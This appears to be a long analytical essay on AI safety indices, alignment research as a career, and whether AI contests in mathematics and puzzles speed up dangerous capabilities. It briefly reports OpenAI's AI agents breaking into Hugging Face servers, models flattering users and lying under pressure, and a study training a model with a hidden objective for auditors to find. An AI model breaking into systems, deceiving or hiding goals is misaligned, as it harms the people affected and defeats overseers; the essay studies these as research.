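Tegmark told Axios that the index was already affecting companies' internal discussions. As evidence, he said that more than half of them had answered the latest questionnaire, whereas at first there had been little or no interest. Participation has risen since the index began, but not recently. Five of the eight companies answered in the winter of 2025, and five of the nine in 2026.

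Some companies seem to have responded to the index. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute issued a press release titled *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025). Five months later, the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) credited Google DeepMind with completing the questionnaire and sharing details of its whistleblowing policy, and the company's grade had risen from C− to C. The institute also advised Meta to answer the questionnaire. Meta did so for the next edition and was the only company whose score went up.

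Whistleblowing policies spread in a similar way. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI was the only company that had published one, and the Future of Life Institute praised it for doing so. Anthropic promised that winter to publish its own, and had done so by the following summer. A race to the top may explain this, but so may a law that California passed in the meantime to protect whistleblowers at AI companies. Legal pressure may also explain Meta's improvement, since it published a fuller safety framework as American and European deadlines approached.

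Nearly all these improvements came from disclosing more. Disclosure is useful, and some of Meta's higher grade reflects a better framework, but answering a questionnaire is far easier than delaying a model. Companies have also backed away from pauses despite the grades. Of the eight companies in both of the last two editions, seven scored lower in 2026, although the institute had changed part of the panel and added indicators for military work and serious incidents.

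A company near the bottom can also stop taking part. xAI answered the questionnaire in 2025 but not in 2026, and its score fell by 0.52. Withdrawing resembles one of the reactions Tesser predicted in people who are outperformed.

Other organisations rank the models themselves, which gives companies less credit for good paperwork. In July 2026 the nonprofit FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which compares how well models' safeguards resist deliberate misuse. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did well, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 did badly, with a gap of more than a hundredfold on FAR.AI's measure. FAR.AI also published a minimum standard consisting only of defences that some developers already use, so the weaker companies know they could do better.

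On 1 December the testing firm Artificial Analysis launched a ranking that raises a model's score for refusing harmful requests and lowers it for refusing harmless ones. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the ranking focuses for now on harms that almost everyone condemns. That makes the scores easier to agree on, but a model could score well and still be hard to control when it works by itself. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes the center's own ranking, which is based on six tests of risky behaviour.

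When there are several rankings, a company can choose the one in which it does best. Google DeepMind comes third of nine in the Future of Life Institute's index, but Google's model was in the weaker half of FAR.AI's much shorter list. Having many scales may be good for self-esteem, as Nozick thought, but it is a drawback for safety, since a company that feels successful has less reason to improve. A single ranking that customers and investors watched would put more pressure on companies, provided it measured the right things.

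There is no good evidence yet that any developer strengthened its safeguards because of its place in one of these rankings. FAR.AI's ranking is four months old and Artificial Analysis's is less than a week old. To find out, researchers would have to run the same test on a company's models before and after a poor ranking, and compare the change with the change at companies that ranked well. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which has reports on 78 models and keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them, might eventually make this comparison possible.

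### Restaurants and heart surgeons

Ratings have a longer record in other industries. In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grades of A, B or C for restaurants to display in their windows. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that restaurants' inspection scores rose and that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20 percent. For years this was a popular example of how publishing a simple grade can make firms safer.

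Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the evidence with more data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before Los Angeles started grading, so illness there was likely to fall anyway. When they applied the original method to other southern counties, which had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent benefit. The grades may have made kitchens cleaner, but there is no longer evidence that they kept people out of hospital.

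This problem is harder to solve for AI ratings. Researchers could check whether better grades went with fewer cases of food poisoning, but nobody can count the catastrophes that a better safety framework has prevented. A company could therefore move from a C to a B without anyone knowing whether the world had become safer.

Ratings can also do harm. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing the death rates of patients who had heart bypass operations. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, compared elderly heart patients in those states with similar patients elsewhere and found that doctors had started to choose healthier patients for surgery. The published figures were adjusted for how ill the patients were, but doctors could see risks that the formula left out, so they could easily protect a hospital's record by avoiding the worst cases.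 Costs rose, and sicker patients did worse than before.

An AI developer can improve its safety ranking by choosing what outsiders get to test, much as a hospital can improve its ranking by turning away sick patients. xAI did something similar when it decided that its honesty rule did not cover a coding model. Most rankings cover only models that the public can use, but the riskiest may be the newest ones, which only the developer's staff have. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only company to disclose how outside testing fitted in with its internal use of a model, and that the testing finished only after staff had been using the model widely for some time.

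Auditors with a right to see unreleased models would make this kind of selection harder. The Future of Life Institute's panel has repeatedly criticised companies for not having independent audits, with little success. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. If they all have auditors by January, the deadline will be a better explanation than the wish for a higher grade from the panel.

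## Can alignment research become a high-status career?

Auditors and rankings put pressure on companies, but individual researchers do the safety work, and they compete for status too. If ambitious young scientists thought that alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably act as intended, was the best way to earn recognition, more of them might choose it over making models more powerful. Unlike a treaty or a shared laboratory, this wouldn't need rival companies or governments to agree.

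### What scientists compete for

The American sociologist Robert Merton argued that scientists compete above all for priority, the credit for finding something first. Nobody can own a law of nature, so recognition is a large part of the reward, and it brings posts, grants and good students. Priority is a positional good, but losing a race for it is rarely ruinous. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found that when teams raced to work out the same protein structure, those beaten to publication received about 20 percent fewer citations than the winners.

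Famous problems also attract people. In 1900 the German mathematician David Hilbert listed 23 unsolved problems. He offered no money, but anyone who solved one could expect lasting fame. Leading scientists can also keep people out of a subject. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues found that when an eminent life scientist died unexpectedly, researchers who had never worked with that person moved into the field and wrote some of its most-cited papers. The leaders of a field therefore probably affect what newcomers dare to work on through what they praise or dismiss.

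### The price of a new subject

Scientists don't change direction easily. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied the US National Institutes of Health, which mostly lets scientists propose their own projects but also sets money aside for topics it chooses. Myers used software to score how closely each call for proposals on these topics resembled the past publications of about 140,000 scientists who could have applied. Myers then estimated how similarity and the size of the fund affected the chance of applying, allowing for the number of rivals each scientist could expect. On average, a scientist had about a 1 in 1,800 chance of applying to any given call.

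Moving a scientist one standard deviation further from past work took a fourfold increase in expected funding. An early version of Myers's paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put this at an extra $1 million a year. The move is small. In Myers's example, a researcher who has tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys switches to a vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV, rather than one against dengue, which is closer to Zika.

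The special calls seem to have attracted more productive scientists, and the benefit may have more than covered the extra cost. Myers (2024) adds in *The Economics of Science* that the changes of direction lasted.

These figures are for biomedical scientists, who may own equipment worth hundreds of thousands of dollars and have spent years learning to use it. An engineer who already trains language models can study whether they deceive people with much the same skills, and a student has little past work to give up. Prestige should therefore attract newcomers and people in neighbouring jobs most easily. But Myers measured the effect of money, and nobody has made a similar estimate for honour.

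### From the margins to a 6 percent acceptance rate

In 2015 Andrew Ng, one of the best-known AI researchers, compared working to stop AI turning evil to working on overpopulation on Mars. A student who heard that would have had good reason to choose another subject. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. That month he and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Yann LeCun, who had shared the award with them, still thought such fears were exaggerated.

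Alignment research later gained academic recognition. The AAAI conference, one of the oldest in AI, introduced a special track on alignment for 2025. That year ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, gave one of its three outstanding paper awards to a study of how easily people can undo a model's safety training.

The UK government's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to bring in researchers from other fields. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* lists Bengio and another Turing Award winner, Shafi Goldwasser, among its advisers. The organisers received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The successful applicants include economists at Yale and MIT and physicists at Stanford.

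The fund grew to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The average project gets about £450,000 in total, which is less than the extra $1 million a year in Myers's early estimate. The economists and physicists may have wanted to work on alignment for other reasons, or may be fitting it in alongside their usual research.

MATS, a nonprofit fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, is about as selective. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports 2,203 applications and 126 offers for the summer of 2026, an offer rate of 5.7 percent. Such a low rate makes a fellowship look prestigious, but it also means that MATS turned away more than 2,000 people. More prestige might attract better applicants, but without more places it would mostly lengthen Hirsch's queue.

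About 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, roughly twice as many as in 2022. This rough count covers only organisations known for such work, so it misses many academics and Chinese groups. OpenAI alone had more than 3,000 employees by then, though many were not researchers.

The money is also small by the industry's standards. The Alignment Project fund is worth less than a day of Anthropic's revenue in the spring of 2026. MATS pays fellows $5,000 a month, plus $8,000 a month for computing. Anthropic's fellowship pays much more, at $3,850 a week (Rumage, 2026, *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*). That is a rate of about $200,000 a year. But in 2025 Meta reportedly offered a few leading AI researchers more than $100 million each.

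A career also needs continued funding. In February 2026 the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round of grants for that summer. The fund's website, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

### Does prestige bring influence?

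Prestigious safety researchers might have more say in what their companies do, because they would be harder to replace. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within days. Staff can change a company's decisions, although in this case they used their power to restore their boss, not to slow the company down.

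Fame did not secure enough support for the leaders of OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI more capable than people. In July 2023, OpenAI promised the team a fifth of its computing power. Its leaders were Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the most admired researchers in the field. Both left in May 2024. Leike complained that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products".

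In April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a fellowship for outside safety researchers. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship*, the announcement came hours after The New Yorker reported that the company had dissolved its superalignment team and another team that studied the company's readiness for advanced AI. A fellowship can raise the standing of safety research without giving researchers a say over the company's products.

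In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, but that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought in METR as an outside evaluator after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety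 ahead of its near-term interests.

If the researchers are right, OpenAI can dismiss safety staff for doing their jobs well. But a company might dismiss anyone who mishandled its secrets, so if OpenAI's account is correct, the case is little evidence of how it regards safety staff. OpenAI has not published enough detail for outsiders to decide which account is right. But students choosing a career will have read both, and the researchers fear that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals has already discouraged open disagreement inside the company.

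### Newcomers may choose what is easy to publish

Of the 2,203 people who applied to MATS, 1,683 chose its empirical track and 687 its theory track (they could choose more than one). Experiments on existing models can produce a paper within months, while work on a theory of how to control much more capable systems may produce nothing for years. The autumn fellowship lasts about ten weeks, which suits experiments better. Applicants may also have chosen the track where they expected more places, since 107 of the 126 people with offers had chosen the empirical track.

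In a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu, which Myers also explains, competition makes this worse. Suppose a neglected problem has a 50 percent chance of becoming important, and there is a 60 percent chance that somebody will have improved on today's solution before then. Someone who solves it today has only a 20 percent chance of being rewarded, although the work has a 50 percent chance of being useful. Solving a popular problem brings credit immediately. More competitors make it more likely that somebody will improve on an early solution, so ambitious people become even more inclined to choose popular subjects.

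Experiments on current models are worth doing, because a theory that fails on them is unlikely to work on later ones. Funders can reserve money and honours for neglected subjects, as the National Institutes of Health does with its special calls. Several of the Alignment Project's grants went to mathematics, learning theory and economics. A long, secure post would probably help more than another prize for the year's best paper, because it gives people time to try ideas that might fail.

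### Safety scores that rise with ability

Honours for safety work are useful only if the judges can recognise it. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything more than general ability. They combined 26 chat models' results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one ability score for each model, which captured about 71 percent of the variation between models. They then checked whether the models that ranked high on ability also ranked high on each safety test.

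| Safety test | What it tests | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts; used in research on supervising stronger models | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating different groups alike | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
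| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's own opinion back | −0.67 |

The 12 ability tests correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average. A thirteenth, equally similar test would correlate with the combined score at about 0.8, so the first four safety tests in the table behave much like ordinary tests of ability. A company could raise its scores on them by training a bigger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. On the last two tests, by contrast, the more capable models did worse, flattering their users more and behaving worse in the games.

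An improvement can be useful even if it correlates highly with capability. If more capable models repeat fewer falsehoods, their users are better off. Researchers also use tests such as QuALITY to see whether a weak judge can supervise a stronger model, which the stronger model's own score doesn't measure. But companies will make their models more capable anyway, so prestige does the most good when it rewards research that bigger models would still need.

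Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a safety test report how closely its scores correlate with models' general ability. In 2025 Ren and others released MASK, which compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. xAI adopted MASK for its rule on lying, then declined to use it on its coding model. Prize committees could also compare the same model before and after a safety technique is applied, which would remove most of the advantage of having a larger model.

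### Where the recruits end up

A safety fellowship might also train people for teams that make models more powerful. Anthropic offered full-time jobs to between 25 and 50 percent of its earlier fellows, and its programme now covers machine learning in general as well as safety. MATS reports that 80 percent of alumni who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security. But some of them work for companies racing to build the most capable models, and others may have moved to capability work.

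Whether an alignment fellowship draws people away from capability work depends on what its fellows would have done otherwise. Suppose a fellowship attracts 100 people and 20 of them end up on capability teams. If 30 would have joined such teams without it, the fellowship has taken ten people away from capability work and is a substitute for it. If only five would have, it has added 15 people to capability work and is a complement.

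MATS tries to limit this by looking for people committed to reducing the risks, "not just a general career in AI". Such screening was easier when the subject was obscure and offered little to anyone who didn't care about it. As the career becomes more prestigious, more applicants will learn to express the right concerns. Some fellows who join a company may still make its models safer, but others could be doing ordinary engineering work within a year.

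### Was it prestige?

Pay, the number of jobs and public worry about AI all rose in the same years as the number of applicants, so the rise in applicants doesn't show that prestige attracted them. Hinton's departure from Google gave the field a famous supporter but also gave people a new reason to fear AI, so any increase in applicants after it could reflect either prestige or fear.

Researchers could test whether people accept lower pay for prestige by adapting the economist Scott Stern's study of biologists. The best scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom, which hides any trade-off between the two, so Stern compared job offers made to the same person. Offers that let the biologists take part in open science tended to pay less. A similar survey could ask people with offers from both safety and capability teams about the pay, how much their colleagues would admire each job,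 and how worried they were about AI before they applied. If equally worried people accepted lower pay for the job their colleagues admired more, prestige would be the most likely reason.

An experiment would give better evidence. A funder could give every successful applicant the same grant but choose half at random to receive a named fellowship and public praise from someone like Bengio, much as Gallus randomly assigned awards to Wikipedia editors. If more of the praised group were still working on alignment three years later, neither money nor worry about AI could easily explain the difference. The funder should also ask applicants what jobs they had turned down, because a fellowship that attracts only physicists and economists doesn't draw anyone away from the race to build AI.

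## When do harmless-looking AI contests speed up dangerous capabilities?

AI companies already compete for honour in board games, reasoning tests and mathematics, where a victory itself hurts nobody. But a model good enough to win may also be better at breaking into computers or designing its own successor, much as the rocket that launched Sputnik could carry a warhead. The winner can then use what it built to move faster in the main competition over AI.

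### Photographs and Go

A contest to label photographs helped start the current period of AI. In the annual ImageNet competition, programs sorted pictures into 1,000 categories, including many breeds of dog. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting millions of internal numbers. They trained it on two graphics cards made for video games. The right label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3 percent of the pictures, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up.

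The winning program had a narrow, harmless skill, recognising things such as dogs, but the method behind it turned out to be useful almost everywhere. The result persuaded companies that large neural networks worked, and Google bought the three men's firm within months. Engineers have since used descendants of the method to read medical scans, pick out faces for police surveillance and build language models.

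AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and the Chinese world number one, Ke Jie, in May 2017. Two months later China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. China would probably have had a plan without the matches, though people often credit AlphaGo's success with provoking it, and the investor Kai-Fu Lee called that success China's "Sputnik moment". China had already named AI as a priority in July 2015, the American government had published its own strategy in October 2016, and two months is not long to write a national strategy. The matches may still have brought the plan more attention and money.

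DeepMind also reused the method. A later version of AlphaGo learned only by playing against itself. In 2024 the company combined the same kind of learning with a language model to attempt the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, and finished one point short of a gold medal.

### From school problems to the Riemann hypothesis

In July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the Olympiad's six problems, enough for gold. Companies could then turn to FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems. The research group Epoch AI had introduced it in November 2024, when the best models solved fewer than 2 percent of the problems. By September 2026 the best score was 94 percent, according to the writer Benjamin Todd. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 percent on the hardest tier.

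Unsolved problems offered more honour. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company's staff heard a rumour on 1 September that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions worth $1 million each. OpenAI set its newest model to work on every prize problem that was still open. About 88 hours later, a group of roughly 10,000 AI agents had proved that the standard equations for fluid motion can break down, because the fluid's speed can grow without limit in a finite time.

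Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported that mathematicians were exchanging rumours about the origins of OpenAI's proof, and that the company denied all the allegations. The rumours involved Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had solved a related problem.

OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the $1 million. Michael Harris, a mathematician at Columbia University, had suggested another motive in June, when he described a "competition to the death" in which the main companies use mathematics to attract investment (The Star, *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities*, 2026). If he is right, success in mathematics helps fund more work on dangerous capabilities.

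In October OpenAI released a large collection of further results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had tried about 4,000 major open problems and published work on 372, including full solutions to 63 percent of those. The paper estimates very roughly that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, the total was between $0.4 million and $4 million, which is far too little to draw resources away from building more capable models.

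On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

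Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for more than two decades, compared the announcement to a private company revealing that it had a million tons of partly enriched uranium. Williams points out that the skill might not extend far beyond mathematics and coding. We can't tell from the proof alone which of them is right.

### What the Fields medallists object to

Three days after OpenAI published its fluid-motion proof, 25 Fields Medal winners issued a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They accept that AI can now solve major problems in many fields, that it could speed up real mathematical understanding, and that their profession will have to adapt. But they object to companies using famous problems as a benchmark.

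The medallists argue that solving a problem is only a proxy for understanding. A great problem used to be solved only when somebody had a new idea, which other mathematicians then spent years simplifying until students could learn it from a textbook. Companies now rush to announce solutions without a proper explanation or credit for earlier work. The medallists fear that a large number of "true/false" answers will stop mathematicians from passing ideas to one another, and that other professions will face the same trouble.

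The Riemann proof later illustrated their point. Alpöge tried to write a version for human readers, and it ran to more than 250,000 pages. He called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

More than 7,200 people had signed the declaration by 16 September, but some mathematicians disagreed with it. Gowers (2026), himself a Fields medallist, agrees in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* that mathematics faces a crisis. But he thinks many good mathematicians care mainly about solving problems and value understanding as a means to that end, and he did not want to call their attitude wrong.

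Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) contains sharper replies. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, found it naive to be surprised that companies have commercial aims. He added that universities had spent decades rewarding people for the number of papers they published, so mathematicians should examine their own incentives too. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind compared solving famous problems to finding longitude at sea, which once brought great rewards and now takes no skill. He accepted that AI disrupts a system that gives prestige to whoever solves a hard problem first, but didn't see this as a reason for regret.

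The declaration is mostly about damage to mathematics and barely addresses whether the contest makes AI more dangerous. But it reveals a harm of redirection that James did not consider. When powerful rivals move into an arena, they may spoil it for the people already there. OpenAI has since consulted an independent group of mathematicians and promised better citations and explanations, according to its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. These steps may reduce the damage, though they do not slow the contest.

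### A test that lasted six months

The ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, in March 2026. A player has to explore each game, work out its rules and goal, and then plan how to win. People could solve every game, while the best AI models scored under 1 percent.

In July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was still doing badly on ARC-AGI-3, although it had already solved a long-standing problem in mathematics. Its low scores were partly due to how the test was set up. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that when the model could keep its earlier reasoning and compress long conversations, it completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

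ARC-AGI-3 was supposed to show what AI could not do. By 3 September, about six months after its launch, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 percent on the standard setup and 99.9 percent with a setup that preserved its reasoning, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model needed fewer moves than the median human on 96 percent of the levels.

ARC-AGI-3 is a poor place to send a dangerous rivalry because it is meant to measure how far AI is from learning any skill as efficiently as a person can, not to reward a narrow skill. Exploring an unfamiliar system, forming a model of it and planning several steps ahead are also useful for breaking into a computer network. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of attacking software, and also won at mathematics and puzzles. These results show that the same product can lead in all three areas, but they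 don't prove that practice at one improved the others, since OpenAI trained the model on all sorts of tasks.

### What carries over?

Companies teach models to reason partly by trial and error. A model attempts a problem many times, a program marks the answers, and training makes the steps behind the correct ones more likely. If five attempts in 100 succeed, training on those five should raise the success rate. The method needs a quick and reliable way to mark answers. Mathematics and programming provide one, because a computer can check a proof or run a piece of code thousands of times a day without a human judge.

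Mathematical contests matter beyond mathematics. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel notes that researchers first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding, and that the models are now useful in many fields. Coding skill in turn helps AI research because AI systems are themselves software, as Clark notes in *Import AI 455* (2026).

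In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Maggie Huan and colleagues trained the same open model on mathematics alone in two ways. The model also improved at other subjects when it learned by trial and error, but often got worse at them when it learned by imitating worked solutions. Whether training for a contest improves other abilities therefore depends on how a company does it, and the leading companies rely heavily on trial and error. Their models are far larger than the one in this experiment, so the effect may be bigger or smaller for them.

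Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects the same burst of progress in AI research within a couple of years, and AI that matches the best experts in every field by 2030. He argues that a long list of solved problems is worth less to mathematicians than it seems, because they want new concepts, while AI companies just want methods that work. A model that can work through thousands of well-defined problems should therefore be even more valuable in AI research than in mathematics. Patel also cites outside evaluators who spent three months at Anthropic and concluded that its progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

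Cindy Wu, a reader of Patel's, objected that the hard part of AI research is choosing what to measure, since a model can easily improve on a badly chosen measure without becoming more capable. Patel answered that researchers already have good measures, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen. That measure works for one stage of training, but it doesn't show that a model can tell which new project is worth a year of computing time. Patel himself says that a model that solves Millennium problems still can't edit his videos.

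Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. For progress to explode, better AI would have to keep finding much more efficient ways to use a fixed supply of computing power. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he puts the chance of this in the next three years at perhaps 10 to 20 percent. His opponent in the debate, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, puts it above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation of work is 2040.

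Erdil's view doesn't make the mathematical contest safe. If computing power limits progress, money matters more, and Harris thinks mathematical victories are a way to raise it. Even a 10 percent chance of an explosion is a large risk to ignore when choosing where companies should compete.

### Genesis: a science programme as a race

In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which applies AI to fields such as fusion, new materials and biotechnology. The Department of Energy is to link its laboratories' supercomputers and data, then use them to train scientific models and AI agents that can test hypotheses and automate research. The department hopes to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade.

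National pride in curing diseases or building fusion reactors is close to what James wanted. But Trump's order compares the programme to the Manhattan Project and presents it as part of a race for dominance in AI. Some of the department's laboratories also design nuclear weapons. An agent that can plan and run experiments on materials may need only modest changes to run experiments on AI. The programme could do much good, but its organisers are trying to win the rivalry with China and have no plan to replace that rivalry with something else.

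Its by-products would be easier to contain if the department built a separate tool for each science. A model that predicts how a metal will crack is little help with hacking, but an agent that can do any scientist's work would help with nearly everything.

### Would it have happened anyway?

A defender of these contests could say that they mostly display abilities that companies would have developed anyway. For example, OpenAI began training the model used for the fluid-motion proof on 28 August, four days before it heard the rumour, so the rumour can't have prompted the training. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to improve reasoning and coding.

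The case is weaker for contests that companies use throughout development. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) reports that the company tests its models on open problems while still building them. A measure that engineers check every week influences what they build, even if it wasn't their reason for starting the work. So a contest that guides training may add much more to a model's abilities than one held after training.

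Public contests can also improve safety by alerting people to abilities that a company might otherwise keep quiet. Computer-checked proofs also remove the need to trust the AI, although people still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they think it does. Programmers can use the same technique to prove that software lacks certain flaws, which would help defenders.

But a correct result can still be dangerous. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers. A fast way to factor them on an ordinary computer would be a major mathematical result, but whoever found it could also use it to read many private messages.

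### Four tests for an arena

A sponsor who wants AI companies to compete somewhere safer could ask:

1. Does winning take a narrow skill, or a model that is better at almost everything?

2. Is the result useful to people outside the contest?

3. Will the methods, tools and money from the contest stay out of the dangerous race? ImageNet shows that a narrow skill does not guarantee this.

4. Does a higher score mean that the system is safer? For the two drivers, this would mean competing to stop in the shortest distance instead of to reach the highest speed.

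| Arena | Narrow skill | Useful result | Little carry-over | Score improves with safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling photographs | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Go | Yes | Hardly | No | No |
| Open mathematical problems | No | Sometimes | No | No |
| ARC-AGI-3 | No | Mainly as a warning | No | No |
| Weather forecasting | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Finding a model's hidden goal | Fairly | Yes | Partly | Yes |

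These are rough judgements, but a sponsor could measure how much training for a contest improves dangerous capabilities. Researchers would train one copy of a model on the contest's tasks, give another copy the same amount of ordinary training, and test both on hacking and AI research. If the first copy gained ten points on the hacking test and the second gained seven, the contest would account for three of the first copy's ten points. Companies could run this comparison before they enter, though they have little reason to publish an embarrassing result.

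Weather forecasting does well on three of the tests. In 2023 DeepMind's GraphCast beat the leading European forecasting system on about 90 percent of the measures its developers compared. The model only forecasts weather, and anyone can check its predictions a few days later. But few people outside the field noticed, and no government announced a national plan in response. People would admire a proof of the Riemann hypothesis partly because it seems to require a powerful general mind, but that also makes the contest risky. The safest arenas may therefore have trouble attracting rivals who want glory.

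A contest to find hidden goals in AI models may be the best compromise. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 paper by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, describes an experiment in which one group trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and four other teams competed to discover it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could talk to the model but could not inspect its workings or its training data, failed. Better methods for finding hidden goals could still speed up the race, since a company that finds faults sooner can release its next model sooner. Earlier safety research had a similar effect. Researchers developed training on human ratings partly to make AI follow people's wishes, but it also helped turn language models into popular products. Better safety methods can tempt companies to move faster, but most people would still prefer companies to compete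 on safety rather than on capabilities.
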